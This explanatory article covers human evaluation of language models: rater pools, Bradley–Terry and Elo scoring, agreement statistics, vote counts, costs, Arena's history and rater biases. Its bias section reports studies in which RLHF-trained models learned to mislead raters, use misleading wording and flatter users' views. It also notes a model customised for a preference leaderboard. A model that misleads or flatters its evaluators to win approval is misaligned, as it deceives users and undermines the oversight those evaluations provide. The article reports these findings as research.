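# Human evaluation of language models: cost, bias and malicious raters

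## How people are used to judge language models

In human evaluation of language models, people called raters judge the text that large language models write. A large language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that has learned from an enormous body of text and writes a reply to whatever a user types in (the prompt). Some raters work for pay and others take part out of curiosity, and companies hire lawyers, doctors or programmers to judge harder material. Developers use the judgements to rank models and to train new ones. Good judgements are slow and expensive to collect, even honest raters reward things besides quality, and careless or malicious raters can corrupt the results.

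### Why people and not a program

A program can score the replies to many prompts without a human rater. For example, it can compare a reply about the boiling point of ethanol with the known value, or run a list-sorting function against tests. A fixed set of tasks scored this way is called an automatic benchmark, and where a good one exists, it is usually cheaper than using human raters.

Open-ended questions have no answer key for a program to check replies against, because two excellent replies might not share a sentence. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) gives "How can the education system be improved?" as representative of the open-ended questions in one of its experiments. A University of Michigan news article on leaderboards (2025) notes that multiple-choice tests measure accuracy on set tasks but not how well a model writes when there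 is no single right answer. As a rule of thumb, NVIDIA advises users of its voting tool to collect human votes when the matter is subjective, such as which of two captions reads better, and to use a metric when there is a ground truth to measure against.

Many real requests involve both correctness and preference. Some summaries of a contract are plainly wrong, and among the rest, some serve a given reader better than others. A rater can weigh both qualities at once, but the result is a preference, which doesn't prove that the chosen answer is true.

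Automatic evaluations also depend on human judgments. The developer of an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares answers in place of a person, has to show that its verdicts match some standard. According to Zhao and colleagues, the most popular automatic evaluations of 2024, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, did this by reporting a high correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site now called Arena. If those votes are inaccurate, the error carries over to every tool that uses them as the standard.

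### What a rater records

In a numerical rating, the rater reads one answer and scores it, often from 1 to 5. Unlike a comparison, a rating can show that every model in a test did badly. But people use the scale differently. One rater may give a 4 where another gives a 3, and the same rater may grade more harshly after fifty answers than after five. An analyst can correct for differences between raters by subtracting each rater's average score, but only with many ratings from each person. Ratings also stop distinguishing between models once most answers are decent, because most of them then get a 4 or a 5.

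In a pairwise vote, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one instead of rating each on a scale. Sometimes the rater can also call a tie. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) attributes the spread of this format to the difficulty of expressing the quality of open-ended answers as one absolute number. The vote records only the order of the two answers, not how far apart they were or whether either was any good. A collection of such votes, or of ratings, is called preference data.

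Rubric grading is more detailed. An expert marks the answer on each criterion in a written list. For a question about mixing two medicines, the list might include naming the dangerous interaction and telling the patient whom to call. The marks show why an answer scored low, which helps whoever has to fix the model. However, experts are expensive, someone has to write the rubric, and faults that it doesn't cover go unmarked.

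Users of a chat product can click thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer to show whether they approve of it, without comparing it with another answer and usually without giving a reason. These ratings cost the company almost nothing and come from people using the model for a real task. However, most users never click, and those who do are not a random sample. A thumbs down also doesn't show whether the answer was wrong or was correct but unwelcome.

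Evaluators can also mix these formats. Zhao and colleagues had raters judge each answer separately on thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style, because they considered a single verdict on a whole answer too coarse. They also suggested asking voters to write down their reasons. Both ideas should give better data, but they slow down every judgement, and a public site that relies on volunteers will lose them if it asks too much.

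### Turning votes into scores

A pile of pairwise votes is not yet a ranking. The standard tool for making it one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. It assigns every language model one number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

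where P is the probability that a rater prefers A's answer. Equal strengths give one half. As a pulls ahead of b, the probability climbs towards 1 and never quite gets there.

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B. The best estimate of P is 0.6, so the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Solving the formula for a − b gives a − b = ln(P/(1 − P)) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. Leaderboards usually convert this difference to the Elo scale, which comes from chess and on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Multiplying 0.405 by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, gives a lead of about 70 points.

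| Share of votes A wins against B | a − b | Lead on the Elo scale |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.040 | 7 points |
| 55% | 0.201 | 35 points |
| 60% | 0.405 | 70 points |
| 75% | 1.099 | 191 points |
| 90% | 2.197 | 382 points |

A small lead on a leaderboard reflects only a slight preference among raters. Seven points can separate first place from second, and with that lead a rater comparing the two models would prefer the leader's answer only 51 times in 100.

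With more than two models, the strengths have to be fitted jointly. For each recorded vote, the formula gives a probability p that A wins, and the vote adds a penalty of −log p if A won or −log(1 − p) if A lost. As Oyarhoseini and colleagues set out, the fitted strengths are the ones with the smallest total penalty, and so make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Only differences between strengths matter, so the analyst fixes one model's strength at zero and measures the others relative to it.

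Because the strengths are fitted jointly, a site can rank hundreds of models without matching every pair. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, the strengths add up and the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should beat C about 69% of the time, even if they have never met. The formula's main assumption is that strengths combine in this way. If raters in fact prefer C to A, perhaps because C is good at just the things A is bad at, the preferences form a cycle that a single line of strengths can't represent. The fitted strengths will then be a compromise, and readers won't be able to tell this from the printed score.

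In chess, Elo is a rule for updating a player's rating after every game. Chatbot Arena once rated models this way, according to the University of Michigan. Whoever runs such a system has to choose how far one win or loss moves a rating. Updating makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes with practice and age, but a fixed language model doesn't change, so there is little reason to let the order of the votes affect its rating. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. Its formula allows only two outcomes, so ties need a separate rule, and a common one counts a tie as half a win for each side.

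### Preference data as training material

Engineers also use the Bradley–Terry formula in training, to fit reward models. A reward model, usually adapted from a language model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number that predicts how much people would like the answer. Engineers fit it to pairwise votes by putting its numbers for the two answers in place of a and b in the formula. Unlike a leaderboard, which has one score per language model, a reward model can score any answer, including the millions that no person will read.

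Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train the language model. The language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting version, because hard optimisation against a reward model tends to produce high-scoring answers that read badly.

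Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the votes, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the answer the rater chose relative to the one the rater rejected. To score an answer, DPO divides the answer's probability under the model being trained by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by a constant. The scores of the two answers then go into the Bradley–Terry formula as before.

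### Measuring whether raters agree

Ranking and training both make sense only if the votes carry some shared signal. The usual check is to have several raters judge the same items and compute kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Full agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and a negative value means that the raters agreed less often than chance would produce.

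Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs. Both choose A on 40 pairs, both choose B on 30, and they split on the other 30, so they agree 70% of the time. In total, the first rater chose A on 60 pairs and the second on 50. If they had voted at those rates without reading anything, both would have chosen A on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and B on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, for a chance agreement of 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.4.

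If the raters still agree 70% of the time but each chooses A 80 times out of 100, perhaps because A's answer always appeared on the left, chance agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%. Kappa drops to 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06, because chance alone would produce almost all of the raw agreement. A percentage of agreement given without a correction for chance therefore deserves some suspicion in a report on human evaluation.

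Fleiss' kappa is the common version for more than two raters. It averages agreement over all pairs of raters and corrects it for chance in the same way. Zhao and colleagues computed it for four computer science students who judged answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. The values ran from about −0.12 to 0.27, depending on the models compared and the quality judged. Four students are a tiny sample, and subjective questions about education policy are a hard case. Still, these raters were trying their best, so a low kappa alone doesn't show that raters were careless.

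### How a vote reaches the Arena leaderboard

Much of the research on careless and false votes uses data from Arena, which was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until January 2026. A visitor types a prompt in Battle Mode, and the site draws two models and shows their answers without naming the models. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the visitor can send follow-up prompts to the same pair. A single vote may therefore cover a whole conversation. The visitor then picks an answer; an earlier introduction by LMArena also listed a tie and rejecting both as options. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote, then draws a new pair.

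Arena hides the models' names so that a brand's reputation does not influence the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast after the names appear and votes from the separate mode where visitors choose the models themselves.

Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, publicly available models typically have equal chances of being chosen for a battle, but the site shows new and leading models more often. At least one model in each battle must be publicly available, and at least 20% of battles must be between two such models. In the rest, one of the two models can be unreleased, and developers test these models under codenames. Arena gives those developers the results in private, along with conversation data to help them improve the model, so the site already supplies data for training as well as ranking. Arena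 tells visitors in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with developers.

Arena records the prompt, the two answers, the two models and the verdict for each vote, then filters out some of the records. Zhao and colleagues reported that in 2024 Arena used bot detection, limited the number of daily votes from one internet address, and removed some copies of the most frequently repeated prompts. They judged these measures better suited to stopping bots than to distinguishing careful voters from careless ones.

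The remaining votes go into the Bradley–Terry fit, reweighted so that a model's score does not depend on how often the site chose to show it. The fit can also include terms for style. LMSYS (2024), the research collective that then ran the site, treated the difference in length between the two answers as an extra competitor with its own strength, and did the same for headers, bold text and lists. The model's own score then estimates its strength with those features held equal. LMArena has released the code for all this as a package called Arena-Rank, which also computes a confidence interval around each score. A public model joins the leaderboard once its rating has stabilised, after at least 1,000 votes and typically more.

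Outsiders can use Arena's open code and data to check the leaderboard's arithmetic, but they can't recompute the full ranking because the company has released too few battles. It reported 50 million community votes between May 2025 and January 2026, and 145,000 battles released for research, about 0.3% as many. Arena still presents the open code and data as a way for anyone to audit the leaderboard.

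### From Berkeley project to $3.1 billion company

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as one of several LMSYS research projects at the University of California, Berkeley. In September 2024 it moved to its own website, and LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) described the move as a way to give it more independence. Zhao and colleagues counted 2,011,939 pairwise votes collected by early October of that year.

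In April 2025 LMArena's founders announced a company, Arena Intelligence Inc. (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup*, 2025). In their announcement, they admitted that they had not fully worked out a business model and promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". The company raised a $100 million seed round in May. In September it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, so it now earns money from some of the firms it ranks. This makes the promise of neutrality matter more than it did when LMArena was a university project, though it is not evidence of bias.

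The company has grown quickly since then. On 6 January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced $150 million in funding at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Later that month it shortened its name to Arena, and in its post about the change it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and 60 million conversations a month. By June its annualised revenue, meaning recent income scaled up to a full year, had reached $100 million, up from $30 million in January, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October 2026 the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, as HedgeCo.Net reported in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

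The ranking also matters to the firms whose models are on it. Zhao and colleagues noted that Google's chief scientist had cited a high place on Chatbot Arena as proof of a new model's success. A place near the top can bring a developer customers and press coverage, and voting is free, so some people will be tempted to cast false votes.

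## Choosing raters, and what enough judgements cost

Arena's voters come to it on their own, but most evaluators have to recruit raters. Raters usually come from five pools: visitors to a free site, who vote in return for using the models; crowdworkers, who take small paid jobs on online marketplaces; vetted panels, whom the evaluator has tested and trained for the task; domain experts, such as doctors or accountants, who judge work from their own field; and a laboratory's own staff.

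| Pool | Pay (from studies of 2025 and 2026) | Speed (rule of thumb) | Competence | Resemblance to real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site visitors | Free use of the models | Fast on a busy site, very slow on a quiet one | Unknown | Close for casual chatbot users |
| Crowdworkers | About $7 to $9 an hour | Hours or days | Fine for everyday text, doubtful on specialist matter | Ordinary people, but judging someone else's prompt |
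| Vetted panel | Usually between crowdworkers and experts | Days or weeks | Known from tests | Depends on whom the evaluator admits |
| Domain experts | About $15 to $150 an hour | Weeks | High in their own field | Close for professional users, poor for the public |
| Laboratory staff | Their salaries | Hours or days | High on technical work | Poor |

### What each pool is good for

Site visitors come closest to real users because they bring their own questions. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study of attacks on Arena, notes that visitors' prompts are more diverse than those in a fixed test. But an operator that offers free model access instead of payment gives up most of its control. It can't choose who votes or which subjects come up, and it can't tell whether someone who asked about tax law would recognise a wrong answer. It also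 can't ask ten people to judge the same pair of answers, which is needed to measure agreement. In that study's voting data, the top five models had between about 14,500 and 77,500 votes each, so their scores were not equally precise. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters would learn little from these votes, because hardly any visitors ask for one and few could judge the result.

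With crowdworkers, the evaluator picks the prompts and can hire hundreds of people at once, and pay is low. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of Chinese legal chatbots, researchers hired undergraduates through an annotation service at $7 an hour to write sample questions. For *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), a Korean benchmark, 23 people prepared exam questions for an average of $8.83 an hour. Neither group judged model outputs, but evaluators hire for both kinds of work in the same labour market. Crowdworkers are more like the general public than lawyers are, but they read a stranger's prompt and have no stake in the answer. Some also rush, so a paid evaluation needs screening.

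A vetted panel costs more to set up. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine-translation evaluation, had 82 ordinary assessors and 35 professional translators first go through worked examples and discuss edge cases together. *RAVEL* (2026), a test of AI writing, recruited 36 people with degrees, mostly in fields such as literature and journalism, and paid $10 for each set of nine texts. Two raters scored each text, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71. This is far higher than the agreement among Zhao and colleagues' four computer science students, although the students had a different task, choosing between answers.

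Experts are the obvious choice when other people could mistake a wrong answer for a right one. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on real professional tasks, such as producing spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. The people recruited to write the tasks had at least four years' experience in the occupation, and 14 on average, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Other experts from the same occupations then compared unlabelled pieces of work. Even these graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, a figure not corrected for chance.

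A developer's own staff know its systems and can start the same day. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, describes one such survey. In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had become too capable for the company's tests of whether it could automate research, so Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. Few people are likely to know that job better, but the post concedes that outsiders may distrust a survey that a developer runs on its own employees. Staff may also recognise their own model's style, and they know which result would please the company.

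Using existing staff as annotators also costs money. Twelve academics annotated research papers for *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) alongside their normal work, at an estimated personnel cost of about €6,300.

### When crowdworkers and teachers disagreed

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) shows that the wrong pool of raters can change a result. The experiment used 200 writing prompts, each with a short story by a person and another by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Three crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and three English teachers scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt.

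The teachers gave the human stories an average of 3.82 for relevance and GPT-2's stories 2.54. Crowdworkers who saw only GPT-2's stories gave them 3.44. Other groups of crowdworkers, who saw only the human stories, gave them 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46 on three different days. Anyone who compared the 3.44 with the 3.46 would have concluded that GPT-2 kept to the prompt about as well as people did.

The problem was partly the raters and partly that they had nothing to compare each story against. When new crowdworkers scored human and GPT-2 stories side by side, they gave the human stories 3.49 and GPT-2's 2.70, so much of the difference reappeared. The teachers distinguished the two sets even though they scored them a week apart.

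Crowdworkers weren't much cheaper than teachers. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 from crowdworkers, $187.50 from teachers the researchers knew personally, and $262.50 from teachers on the freelance site Upwork. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) reports teacher pay of at least $28 an hour for similar work, compared with about $20 in the 2021 experiment.

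GPT-2's stories often wandered off the prompt within a few sentences. Current models rarely do this, so the experiment can't show how well crowdworkers would judge them. If anything, the faults are now harder to spot. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, describes researchers already switching from crowdworkers to teachers or trained raters as generated text improved. It also cites work on summaries where crowdworkers judged some qualities adequately but struggled with usefulness and repetition. An evaluator can therefore give crowdworkers the criteria they judge adequately and pay experts only for the rest.

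### How many votes are enough

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether raters prefer model A to model B. If they have no preference, A's share of n independent votes varies around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which happens by chance one time in twenty.

Now suppose A's true share is 50% plus some gap d. The observed share then scatters around that higher value. It will cross the threshold in 80% of evaluations if the true share lies 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Statisticians call this 80% the power of the test. The gap therefore has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

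d = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, which gives n = (1.4/d)² = 1.96/d²

(The second 1.96 is 1.4 squared and matches the threshold only by coincidence.) If the true share is 55%, d is 0.05 and n is about 780. If it is 52%, d is 0.02 and n is about 4,900.

| A's true share of votes | Lead on the Elo scale | Independent votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 points | about 200 |
| 55% | 35 points | about 780 |
| 52% | 14 points | about 4,900 |
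| 51% | 7 points | about 19,600 |

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it, so an evaluator should decide in advance how small a difference would matter. A firm choosing a model for customer emails probably doesn't care about 14 Elo points and would do better to pick the cheaper model. It can still use 200 votes to find out whether one model is clearly preferable. If those votes show no significant difference, the models may still differ, because a test of this size would usually miss a 55% preference.

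If a fifth of votes are ties, the evaluator needs about 6,100 votes to get 4,900 that favour one side. Comparing two models indirectly takes even more votes. If A and B are each compared only with a third model of similar strength, the estimated difference between A and B includes the uncertainty of both results. Each pairing also gets only half the votes, so the evaluator needs four times as many in total, or about 19,600 to detect a 14-point lead. This is one reason why a leaderboard with many models needs so many votes.

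### Repeated votes by the same rater

The formula assumes that votes are independent, but votes by the same person usually aren't. A rater who likes long answers will keep favouring the wordier model, so their fiftieth vote provides less information about other people's preferences than their first.

Let ρ be the correlation between two votes by the same rater, and σ² the variance of one vote. If a rater casts m votes, the variance of their sum is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of votes adds ρσ². Independent votes would give only mσ². Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which repetition inflates the variance:

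1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 20 raters cast 50 votes each and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The evaluator pays for 1,000 votes but gets the precision of about 1,000/3.45 = 290 independent votes. If ρ were 0.01, the same 1,000 votes would be equivalent to about 670. The 0.05 is only an assumption, so an evaluator should estimate ρ from a pilot, which requires a record of who cast each vote.

More votes from the same 20 people soon stop helping. As each rater casts more votes, the effective number of votes approaches a limit of 20/ρ, here 400. With that correlation, 20 raters can't reliably detect even a 55% preference, however long they work. This limit doesn't apply when the raters are the whole population of interest. If a clinic's six doctors are the only people who will use the model, the clinic wants to measure their personal tastes and need not treat them as a sample of a larger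 group.

A simple remedy is to cap the number of judgements per person. *Style Over Substance* (2023) allowed each crowdworker at most 20 and collected about 5,300 from 377 workers, an average of 14 each. At ρ = 0.05, those are equivalent to about 3,200 independent judgements, whereas 5,300 from 20 people would be equivalent to about 370.

Without a cap on judgements per rater, a few people tend to do most of the work. In the story experiment by Karpinska and colleagues, most crowdworkers rated only one or two stories, while a very few rated more than half of them. The average number of judgements per rater can hide this imbalance. Suppose three people cast 200 votes each and 200 people cast two each, for a total of 1,000. The average is only about five per person, but if every vote counts equally, the effective number of votes is about 140 at ρ = 0.05. Giving the three heavy voters less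 weight would raise it to about 440.

Votes also cluster by prompt. Nine verdicts on one coding problem are good evidence about that problem but much weaker evidence about coding in general. The same formula applies, with m as the number of votes per prompt. Different raters' votes may also be correlated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful conditions shared across a workforce could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. That would reduce the effective number of votes and could also bias the result, and collecting more votes from the same workforce would not remove the bias. They propose a way to test this hypothesis, but the effect has not yet been measured. The paper also points out that analysts often lack rater IDs for preference data, so they can't calculate even the ordinary clustering by rater.

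### What 4,900 comparisons cost

A vote costs the rater's hourly pay multiplied by the time it takes. Published rates for experts vary widely. The legal experts who checked material for *LexPilot* earned $15 an hour. Postgraduates earned $30 an hour plus bonuses for checking an automated test of how well models understand books (*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, 2025). METR assumed $150 an hour for machine-learning specialists in a 2026 cost comparison, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

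The time per judgement varies even more. The two *LexPilot* experts each reviewed 800 short legal questions in 15 hours, or just over a minute per question. In *GDPval*, experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task.

Two budgets for the 4,900 comparisons show the difference between pools:

- **Crowdworkers.** The assumed pay is $8.83 an hour, the Korean rate. The assumed time is five minutes per comparison, which was the median for ordinary assessors in *Beyond Prompts*.
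- **Experts.** The assumed pay is $30 an hour, the postgraduates' rate. The assumed time is 14 minutes, the median for the professional translators in the same study.

Both budgets assume that comparing two chatbot answers takes as long as judging a translated segment, and both leave out platform fees, recruitment and the cost of running the models.

| | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | $0.74 | $7.00 |
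| 4,900 comparisons, each by a different rater | 408 hours, $3,600 | 1,143 hours, $34,300 |
| Same precision, with 17 votes per rater after 15 practice items | 1,384 hours, $12,200 | 3,875 hours, $116,300 |

The bottom row is more realistic, because evaluators don't hire 4,900 people for one vote each. New raters also need practice. The teachers in the 2021 story experiment said it took them 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale. If practice takes as long as c votes, the cheapest number of votes per person is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ), a result from survey statistics. With c = 15 and ρ = 0.05, that is about 17. The clustering factor is then 1.8, so the evaluator needs about 8,800 votes from roughly 520 raters, plus their practice. Few evaluators could find 520 translators, let alone 520 cardiologists, so an expert evaluation can usually detect only larger gaps.

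In these budgets, an expert vote costs about nine and a half times as much as a crowdworker's, partly because experts are paid more. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), for instance, expert raters earned double the hourly wage of ordinary ones. The time raters take can matter as much as their hourly rate, and the translators in *Beyond Prompts* took nearly three times as long over each segment.

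Still, experts can be cheaper if they see a difference that the crowd misses. Suppose crowdworkers would prefer A 52% of the time and experts 57%. The crowdworkers would need 4,900 votes, which cost $3,600, while the experts would need only 400, which cost $2,800. The number of votes needed falls with the square of the gap between the preference rate and 50%, so at these prices experts are cheaper if their gap is more than about 3.1 times the crowd's. A small pilot with both groups would give a rough estimate of that ratio.

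The minutes per item are the weakest assumption. *Beyond Prompts* contrasts its own times with about 68 seconds per segment in earlier work by Kocmi and colleagues, a speed that would cut the simple crowdworker budget from $3,600 to about $800. Timing the task before setting the pay is safer. *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026) took this approach. The researchers worked through their own task for six hours, then paid their five student raters $0.50 per example, a rate meant to give at least the minimum wage. That rate may be a little low, since people who designed a task probably do it faster than newcomers.

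Some published totals cover preparing the data rather than judging model answers. For *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), 38 experts received $48,700 for annotating and cleaning the data, while 18 experts took part in a separate manual evaluation of model answers. The roughly $14,000 spent on KMMLU-Pro was also for preparing questions. Of the 45 earlier studies that Karpinska and colleagues surveyed in 2021, 35 didn't report what they paid, and 14 didn't report the number of raters.

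### Why longer tasks cost more to judge

Many models now work as agents, carrying out long jobs with software and files instead of writing one reply. To compare two finished spreadsheets, a rater has to read the brief, open the source files, check the formulas and look for what is missing. Fewer people are qualified to do this work, and each gets through fewer comparisons in a day.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan et al.) reports unusually full figures. Each of its 220 public tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average to complete. Grading a comparison took over an hour on average, and the 109-minute first reviews cost $86 each at median wages, or about $47 an hour. The paper says this rate is probably too low for such experienced people. Each model produced three answers per task and three graders judged each answer, making 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons per model.

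At one hour each, those comparisons would cost about $94,000 per model, or about $170,000 at $86 each. Graders could rank several pieces of work together, which would have saved some time. The 1,980 verdicts are also less precise than 1,980 independent ones, because there are nine for each task. Assuming verdicts on the same task correlate at 0.2, they are as precise as about 760 independent votes, roughly enough to detect a 55% preference. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader as a cheaper substitute, though the paper still recommends human experts.

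Detecting a 52% preference on such tasks would take 4,900 comparisons, even if all were independent. They would cost about $420,000 at $86 each and take about 8,900 hours. Fifty experts working 20 hours a week would need about nine weeks, and a newer model might be released before they finished.

As models improve, evaluators also need longer tasks to test them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that public models are quickly improving at skills relevant to AI research, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. Review in *GDPval* took about 27% as long as the work. If that proportion held for a 27-hour task, one comparison would take more than seven hours and cost about $345 at the same wages, and 4,900 comparisons would cost about $1.7 million. A program can score some long software tasks without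 human review, but many professional documents can't be tested this way.

METR instead pays skilled professionals to do the tasks themselves, and uses their times, which it calls baselines, to measure how hard each task is. This also gets expensive as tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. That is over $300 an hour, twice the rate METR assumed for machine-learning work.

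Collecting fewer human baselines saves money but makes the results less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's estimates of the length of task each model can complete half the time. METR had treated the average time of successful human attempts as exact, although some tasks had few attempts and others had no successful ones. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the estimates by 28% to 47%. The rate at which those task lengths double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A small number of human baselines was therefore enough to show how fast models are improving, but not to estimate precisely the length of task a given model can complete.

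## What honest raters reward besides quality, and why they disagree

If most raters favor longer answers, collecting 50,000 votes instead of 5,000 will measure that preference more precisely but won't remove it. Such biases affect even people who read both answers and try to choose the better one.

### Length and formatting

A longer answer is more likely to contain what the rater is looking for. It also takes longer to check, so a busy rater may treat its length as a sign of effort or knowledge. Headers, bold text and lists help a rater find the main points quickly, but they can also make an answer seem better organised than it is.

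Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows how large the length effect can be. Scale, which sells human-labelled data, runs a chat service whose registered users occasionally see two answers side by side, without the models' names, and either choose one or call both good or both bad. The left-hand answer won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

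Most pairs differ by much less than that. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements of 2,205 answer pairs in seven languages, and the two answers differed by about 91 words on average. Length will therefore usually matter less than Scale's two extremes suggest.

Scale's figures also don't show how much of the preference for length is a bias, because a longer answer may be more complete. *Style Over Substance* provides cleaner evidence, from crowdworkers and experts who compared deliberately flawed answers. They rated answers with factual errors higher than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes, although factual errors are worse for most purposes.

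Scale's users also preferred richer formatting. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth place to fifth once Scale adjusted for formatting alone. Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but says that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern.

### Confidence and flattery

A rater who doesn't know the right answer has to rely on other evidence, such as how sure the writer sounds. This works fairly well with people, who often hedge when they are guessing, but a language model can write a false sentence in the same tone as a true one.

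*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) asked raters to judge answers generated to vary in assertiveness and complexity. Raters preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgements of which answers contained errors. Their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistencies.

Surge AI makes a much harsher claim about Arena. It re-read 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches, so the answer was wrong by almost a factor of two. In another, the winning answer misplaced a line that Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*.

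Surge sells expert annotation, so it gains if customers lose faith in free public votes. It doesn't explain in its post how it picked the 500 votes or who re-read them. A reviewer with a firm opinion on every pair would disagree with about half of a set of random votes, so a 52% disagreement rate would mean that Arena's votes contain no information about quality. But the same number could also come from a sample with many close calls, or from counting ties as disagreements. The two examples show that voters sometimes reward plain errors, but the 52% is not a usable estimate of how often they do.

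Training can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), raters had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. RLHF made the model more convincing without making it more accurate. Raters' false positive rate (how often they accepted a wrong answer as right) rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

A later experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a similar pattern in the wording of answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. In a test set about a marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The experiment didn't measure how many people were deceived. An evaluator comparing a model before and after preference training should still give raters a way to check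 facts, or the comparison may overstate the improvement.

Raters also tend to reward flattery, because an answer that agrees with their opinions seems reasonable to them. Sharma and colleagues, as described by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, analysed existing preference data and found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to win. Arena visitors are especially exposed to this because they judge answers to their own questions, while a paid rater reading someone else's prompt has less reason to be pleased by agreement.

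*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) measured the effect of a cheerful tone on Arena votes. An AI model sorted answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive (enthusiastic and highly encouraging). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

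These win rates reflect the other traits of cheerful models as well as their tone. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting as well, a positive tone still helped, but its effect looked small compared with that of length. Emojis had an effect close to zero, which contradicts Surge's claim that they are an easy way to climb the leaderboard. After the full adjustment, Claude 3.7 rose in the ranking, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell. Meta had customised that version of Maverick for human preference, according to an Arena statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

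### Order of presentation

Raters judge the second answer they read against the first, and a rater who finds the first good enough may only glance at the second.

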